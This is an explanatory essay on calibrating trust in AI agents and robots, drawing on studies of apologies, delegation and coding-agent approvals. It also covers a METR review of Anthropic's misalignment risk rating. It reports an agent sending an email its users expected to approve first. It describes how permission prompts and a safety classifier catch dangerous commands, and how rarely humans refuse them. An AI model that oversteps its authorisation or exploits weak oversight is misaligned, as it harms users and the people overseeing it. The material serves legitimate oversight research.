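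Under the scoring rules, participants should have steered the robot by hand, which earned 30 points. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot therefore earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, 17.5 fewer than steering it. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending.

By the model's estimate, people sent the robot on every simple delivery when their trust was high and on 51% of them when it was low. They therefore lost about 8.6 points per delivery when trust was high, and sent the robot too often even when trust was low. (Some may have been happy to lose points to avoid the work of steering.) A message that succeeded as repair by keeping trust high therefore lowered the participant's score.

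Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people which apologies they preferred from a chatbot that had made a mistake with a fictional user. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm. After each apology, the chatbot corrected its mistake in the same way.

Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies most and rote ones least. After a chatbot suggested careers based on a gender stereotype, however, they preferred the empathic apology, and some saw the explanation, which pointed to biased training data, as an excuse. After the chatbot invented a citation, they had no clear preference.

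The study did not measure whether any apology changed people's trust or their later use of the chatbot. People did not clearly prefer the explanatory apology for the invented citation, but it was the most useful of the three. It stated that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, so a reader who took it seriously would check the replacement citation too.

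### Restoring trust is not the same as calibrating it

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as an act by an autonomous system to raise someone's trust after a violation has lowered it. By this definition, a repair works whenever trust rises. But regaining trust helps the person only if their trust had fallen too far.

Most repair studies measure restoration, meaning how much of the lost trust comes back, and not calibration, meaning whether trust matches the system's reliability. Naderi and colleagues' robot was scripted to fail, so it has no true reliability on real deliveries to compare with a trust score of 65.6. A return to 76.5 would not have been a sensible goal either, since participants would then have given the failure no weight.

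Suppose the accountant expected her program to be right 95% of the time before it misfiled the invoice, 75% of the time afterwards, and 95% again after a well-written apology. A study of restoration would record a complete recovery, but whether that recovery is good for her depends on why the program failed.

| Cause of the failure | True success rate | Her error before the apology | Her error after the apology |
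|---|---|---|---|
| A fluke | 95% | 20 points too low | None |
| A recurring fault | 86% | 11 points too low | 9 points too high |
| A general weakness that the maker promises to fix but doesn't | 75% | None | 20 points too high |

The error was a fluke, caused by a coffee stain that hid the date on the invoice. If the program had been right on 95 of the 100 invoices she had checked, one more error should have lowered her expectation only to about 94%. Her expectation fell further than that, and the apology corrected the overreaction. An explanation would have been better still, because she could have checked it by looking at the stain. The firefighting robot's refusal was similar, since the robot had a good reason and came back soon afterwards.

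**A recurring fault.** The program misreads dates on foreign invoices. It is right on 50% of those, which are a fifth of the total, and on 95% of the rest, so it is right on 86% overall. Some repair is justified because her expectation of 75% is too low, but the apology raises it above 86%. An explanation that names the fault could give her accurate expectations for both domestic invoices (95%) and foreign ones (50%), which a general rise or fall in trust cannot do.

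**A promise with no fix behind it.** The program is right 75% of the time, the maker promises that the error won't happen again, and nothing changes. Her lower trust was accurate until the promise raised it. The hospital robot was much like this. Some of its messages promised that the mistake would not recur, but its success rate stayed at 75%. (Each delivery introduced a robot with a new name, so participants may have thought that a promise covered only the robot that had failed.)

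The accountant can test such a promise. If a real fix would raise the program's success rate from 75% to 95%, she could count the program's errors on the next 20 invoices. There is a 91% chance of three or more errors if nothing has changed, and an 8% chance if the fix is real. She could also run the program again on the invoices it got wrong, although the maker might have corrected only those cases.

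Esterwood nevertheless gives a good reason to care about restoring trust: a robot that has improved after its mistakes may never get the chance to show it, because people work around it. The theory of relationship equity suggests that goodwill can give it that chance. But this supports repair after a real improvement, when people trust the system less than its performance now warrants. Esterwood advises that robots should master a task before they try to win back trust.

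The small average effect in the 2025 meta-analysis is therefore hard to interpret. People who ignored the robots' apologies were judging well if most of the robots had not improved, but were too harsh if the failures were flukes. To find out whether repair improves calibration, researchers could independently vary whether the system apologises and whether its developer actually fixes the fault, and ask participants how often they expect the system to succeed. An apology that improves calibration should raise these estimates more when the fault has been fixed. If it raises them equally in both cases, it only makes people more trusting.

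### Lowering trust on purpose

Trust dampening is an action meant to lower a principal's trust when that trust exceeds the system's capability. Naderi and colleagues' examples are disclosing a robot's limits and displaying its confidence. Dampening can be the right response before anything has gone wrong, such as when a program has a perfect record on easy invoices and the firm is about to give it hard ones, or when an answer was right by luck.

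Dampening is useful only when it moves reliance towards the better choice, which depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as on the system's reliability. In the hospital experiment, suppose a notice told participants that the robot fails on one delivery in four and that they would earn more by steering it. Someone who had been sending it every time and switched to steering would gain an average of 17.5 points per delivery. If the robot instead succeeded 90% of the time, sending it would earn 35 points on average, and anyone who switched to steering because of a general warning about robots would lose an average of 5 points per delivery.

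A system can also reduce reliance by changing how it works. Naderi and colleagues suggest that after two failures in a row, a robot should switch to a mode in which it asks a person to confirm its work. If errors are independent, a system that is right 95% of the time will trigger this rule after 420 tasks on average, and one that is right 75% of the time after 20, so the rule takes effect much sooner for less reliable systems. But it can't respond to failures that nobody notices.

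Some corrective action can prevent a failure. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that a robot check the assumptions behind a request before it acts. For example, if someone wants to put out a fire with water, the robot would check whether the fire involves an electrical source. They tested only whether the method could identify false assumptions in ten everyday cases, so its effect on trust is unknown.

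After a failure, the same message can both repair trust and dampen it. For the recurring fault, the maker could apologise, explain that the program misreads foreign dates, and ask the accountant to check every foreign invoice until an update arrives. The apology might persuade her to keep using the program for domestic invoices, while the warning lowers her excessive trust in it for foreign ones. A vague warning that the program can make mistakes would not repair or dampen her trust well.

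The maker may have little reason to send such a message if it earns more from heavier use. The accountant may have to dampen her own trust, for example by making it a rule to check 50 invoices carefully after every update, however good the program's record. Warnings, like the labels on flattering chatbots, can change what people think of a system without changing what they do, and a rule like this also addresses that weakness.

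## Deciding how much to delegate to AI agents

An agent can act on a mistake before anyone has checked it, whereas an adviser's mistake does no harm until someone acts on it. Suppose the accountant's firm replaces her program with an agent that can read her email and pay suppliers from the firm's bank account. She now has to judge whether each payment is correct and whether the agent had the authority to make it. If the firm is withholding money from a supplier because of a dispute and the agent pays the full amount owed, the amount is right but the payment is unauthorised. This is an integrity failure, whereas paying the wrong amount would be a competence failure.

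A good record on the first question is weak evidence on the second, because it may include few occasions when the agent could have overstepped. Suppose the agent has handled 1,000 invoices and calculated every amount correctly. At 95% confidence, its error rate on amounts is at most about 0.3%. But only 12 of those invoices were on hold, and the agent correctly left them all unpaid. With so few cases, it could still overstep up to 22% of the time at the same confidence level. If the accountant approved every payment herself, the agent never had the chance to overstep, so she has no evidence of what it would do alone.

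The evidence a principal needs also depends on what happens to the output. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, give the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, she mainly needs it to be correct and to fit the surrounding code. If the agent adds the same patch without review, she also needs to know how much damage a failure would do and how consistently the agent behaves, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the software fails. (Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it.)

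### Regretting what an agent did

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how 20 computer science students reacted when an agent acted for them. The students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, and rated it from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
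| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Most of the students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 objected to the agent sending it without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", dissatisfaction with an agent for doing more than the user would have authorised rather than for making an error. The students trusted the agent less with the email than with the other tasks, but did not reject it altogether.

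It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to write and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still expected it to stop for a review first. So the study is better evidence that people want to approve a final step even after asking for it. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain part of the fall in trust.

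Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted to an action being irreversible and visible to someone else, not simply to high stakes. The assignment task had higher stakes and caused no such reaction, but there the agent only identified a file and submitted nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, even though this action was private and easy to undo, so some of the discomfort may come from not being told.

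### When a check is worth its cost

The students wanted a check before the email went out. A principal who wants the lowest expected cost should check a piece of work when:

error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

If a wrong payment costs the firm $500, and a check costs $5 of the accountant's time and catches 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1.25%. At a 2% error rate, each check prevents an average of $8 in losses. At 1%, it prevents only $4, which is less than the check costs.

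The chance of catching an error should include only errors caught in time. Nobody can recall an email that has already reached a professor, so a check after sending has a catch rate of zero. If the bank can reverse a payment within a day, however, the accountant can check it that evening.

An agent's output and its authority to act may also need separate checks. Recalculating a payment might take several minutes, but the accountant can recognise a payment she doesn't want to make almost at once. Suppose a glance costs 50 cents and catches 95% of unwanted payments. Even if only one payment in 200 is unwanted, the glance saves about $2.38 on average. She could reasonably stop recalculating amounts but still look at each payment before approving it.

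The rule leaves out the evidence that a check also provides about the agent's error rate. Suppose the accountant is 90% sure that this rate is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has raised it to 3%. Her expected error rate is 1.2%, so a $5 check saves $4.80 on average, and under the rule she should stop checking. But if the rate is 3%, each unchecked payment will cost her an average of $7 more than a checked one, and without checks she may never learn that the rate has risen.

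She could instead check a random 100 of the next 1,000 payments, which costs $20 more on average than it saves. If she finds two or more errors, she checks the other 900. She has a 70% chance of finding that many if the error rate is 3%, and a 19% chance if it is 1%. After allowing for false alarms, the information is worth about $280 on average, far more than the $20.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

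Coding agents provide some of the best evidence of how supervision changes with longer use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

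Experienced users therefore seem to approve fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent works. They may step in more partly because they approve less, since someone who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting. The data also don't show that the same people changed, because those who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. Anthropic adds in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reprinted by The Greek Courier) that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift away from it may reflect users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

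Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, citing an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, so a principal who won't delegate a five-hour task at those odds may be trusting the model the right amount.

Having users approve each action may not be much of a safeguard. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect supervisor will approve 97% of them.

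An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reports that the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files, but low stakes alone don't explain why testers refused less often as the session went on.

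The table shows how high the error rate has to be to justify a $5 check that could prevent a $500 loss.

| Share of errors the check catches | Error rate that justifies the check |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% |
| 17% | 5.9% |
| 13.6% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 20% |

Clicking "approve" costs much less than $5, so the real thresholds are lower, but they rise in the same proportion. Each extra request also makes people less attentive to the next one, which the simple rule doesn't account for. Making fewer requests, about more important actions, could therefore prevent more harm.

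In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. This figure doesn't count safe commands blocked by mistake, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

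Requiring a person to approve actions after the classifier would have stopped few additional dangerous commands. People refused only six (5%) of the 116 that the classifier let through. The value of a second check depends on the share of the first check's misses that it catches, which can be much lower than the share of all dangerous commands it catches when used alone.

People appear to be more selective about larger decisions. According to ITmedia, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. They may think harder about plans, or the plans may differ more often from what they want. In either case, they are judging the agent's proposals against their own purpose, which they know. Lumbroso warns that someone who understands nothing about an agent's work can satisfy a rule that asks only for approval. He suggests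 that when an agent reports on finished work, it should list whatever it did not verify, which would at least give the reader somewhere to start checking.

### What people say and what they hand over

People can use an AI tool regularly without trusting it, or trust it without using it regularly. V and colleagues cite a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users accepted few of an AI tool's initial suggestions. This fits the earlier finding that many developers use coding assistants whose accuracy they distrust. However, low acceptance doesn't establish distrust, since a suggestion can be useful even to someone who rewrites it. Developers who reject most suggestions may still approve nearly every permission request, because their work is held up until they answer.

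In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati found that people often want to keep control of a system they trust. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students, each reviewed an AI's answers to questions about seven videos. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully.

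Participants chose to verify in 58.7% of trials and to delegate fully in only 12.2%. When they rated their trust 3 or 4, they kept control 79.3% of the time. Trust did matter, since they delegated fully in 12% of the trials they rated 3 and 42% of those they rated 4. They became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust ratings did not rise. Familiarity or fatigue could explain this.

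These choices were only intentions, because participants handed over nothing and lost nothing if they chose badly. Someone who says she will verify an answer might watch the whole video again or glance at one frame. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording "delegation traces", which describe what people do while they work with a system. A trace has three parts:

- **Scope:** how much of the task the person hands over, and how central that part is.
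- **Oversight:** what the person inspects, corrects or verifies.
- **Recovery:** whether the person notices a problem and takes back control, and what happens as a result.

For example, the accountant might ask the agent to write 40 payment reminders. She might then read six, find a wrong name, stop the batch and correct the rest by hand. A questionnaire might record only that she "verified" the work, while the trace would show that she read 15% of it before she found a problem and stopped the agent before it sent anything. The researchers have not yet tested the method. Traces alone also can't show whether reading six reminders was enough, which depends on the error rate and the harm an error would do.

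### Why the grounds for trust matter

Organisations also have to decide how far to trust AI systems, sometimes with much more at stake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend, known as misalignment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February.

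In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

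METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. An earlier METR review (2026) had similarly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. It is useful for any principal to judge the support for a safety conclusion separately from the conclusion itself, because two systems that are equally safe today may not stay equally safe.

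A simple calculation shows why. A model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable of causing one, it tries to, and the safeguards fail. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The figures below are invented.

| Main ground for trust | Model is capable | Model tries | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once the model is certainly capable |
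|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Training and safeguards | 50% | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Both models are equally risky now, but as they become more capable, the first becomes 100 times as risky and the second only twice as risky. Even the second row is optimistic, because it keeps the other two probabilities fixed, and a more capable model might also be better at evading safeguards or hiding its goals. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

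Trust that depends on limited capability therefore needs to be reviewed by a set date, and reviews may need to become more frequent. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) At twice the pace, a judgement that once held for a year might now hold for six months.

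The date is also becoming harder to predict. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

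Outsiders who rely on METR also have to decide how far to trust its reviews. The October review drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. METR saw much more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know which conclusions they cannot check.

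The accountant can apply the same reasoning to her agent. If she trusts it because it has no access to the bank account, that trust should end when the firm gives it access, no matter how long its record is. But if she trusts it because it has repeatedly left suspended invoices unpaid when it could have paid them, she has some reason to keep trusting it.

### When the principal is a language model

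AI agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, so a language model can be a principal too. V and colleagues describe software projects in which one agent writes the requirements, another designs the program and a third writes the code. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and no agent corrects an earlier mistake, the product will be right only 77% of the time. Lumbroso adds that an agent rewarded only for approval learns what its supervisor will accept, and that this error can grow with each layer of supervision.

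In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested how well seven language models decide when to rely on imperfect partners. Each of the 324 scenarios required three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it, help the partner or take over. The models knew the rules governing the partner's performance and the cost of every action, so the researchers could work backwards from the last decision to find the choice with the lowest expected cost across current and later decisions.

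The table shows how often each model made the best choice all three times. The last column covers 15 scenarios in which the best first choice gave a slightly worse immediate result but revealed something about the partner that improved later decisions.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Chose to learn (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 |
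| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 |

In one scenario, models had to plan a route with two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, and this information reduced the total expected cost of the three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each reserved both routes, the option with the slightly lower immediate cost.

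Some models also checked too much. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was not to test either partner before starting, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. A check is worth paying for only if its result might change what the principal does.

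Claude Sonnet 5 was therefore too willing to pay for tests and too reluctant to learn from ordinary work. In seven pairs of closely matched scenarios, it paid for a useful audit every time but never divided the work in a way that would have taught it something similar. Counting how often a model checks its partners would not have shown this pattern.

Changing behaviour in response to evidence did not guarantee the best choice either. The researchers gave the models 36 pairs of histories to test whether they changed their decisions when the evidence called for it and kept them when it did not. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in every pair, but made the best choice in both histories in only 86.1% of pairs. In one pair, it should have kept an ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switched to a performance contract after a failure. Instead, it chose the performance contract after the success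 and an even more protective one after the failure.

Most of these mistakes had minor consequences. On a scale from 0 for the best available choice to 100 for the worst, the models' average scores ranged from 0.22 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.99 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Real work could be harder because an agent would have to estimate how reliable its partner is and how serious an error would be. Even with better estimates, an agent might still make mistakes. In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones.
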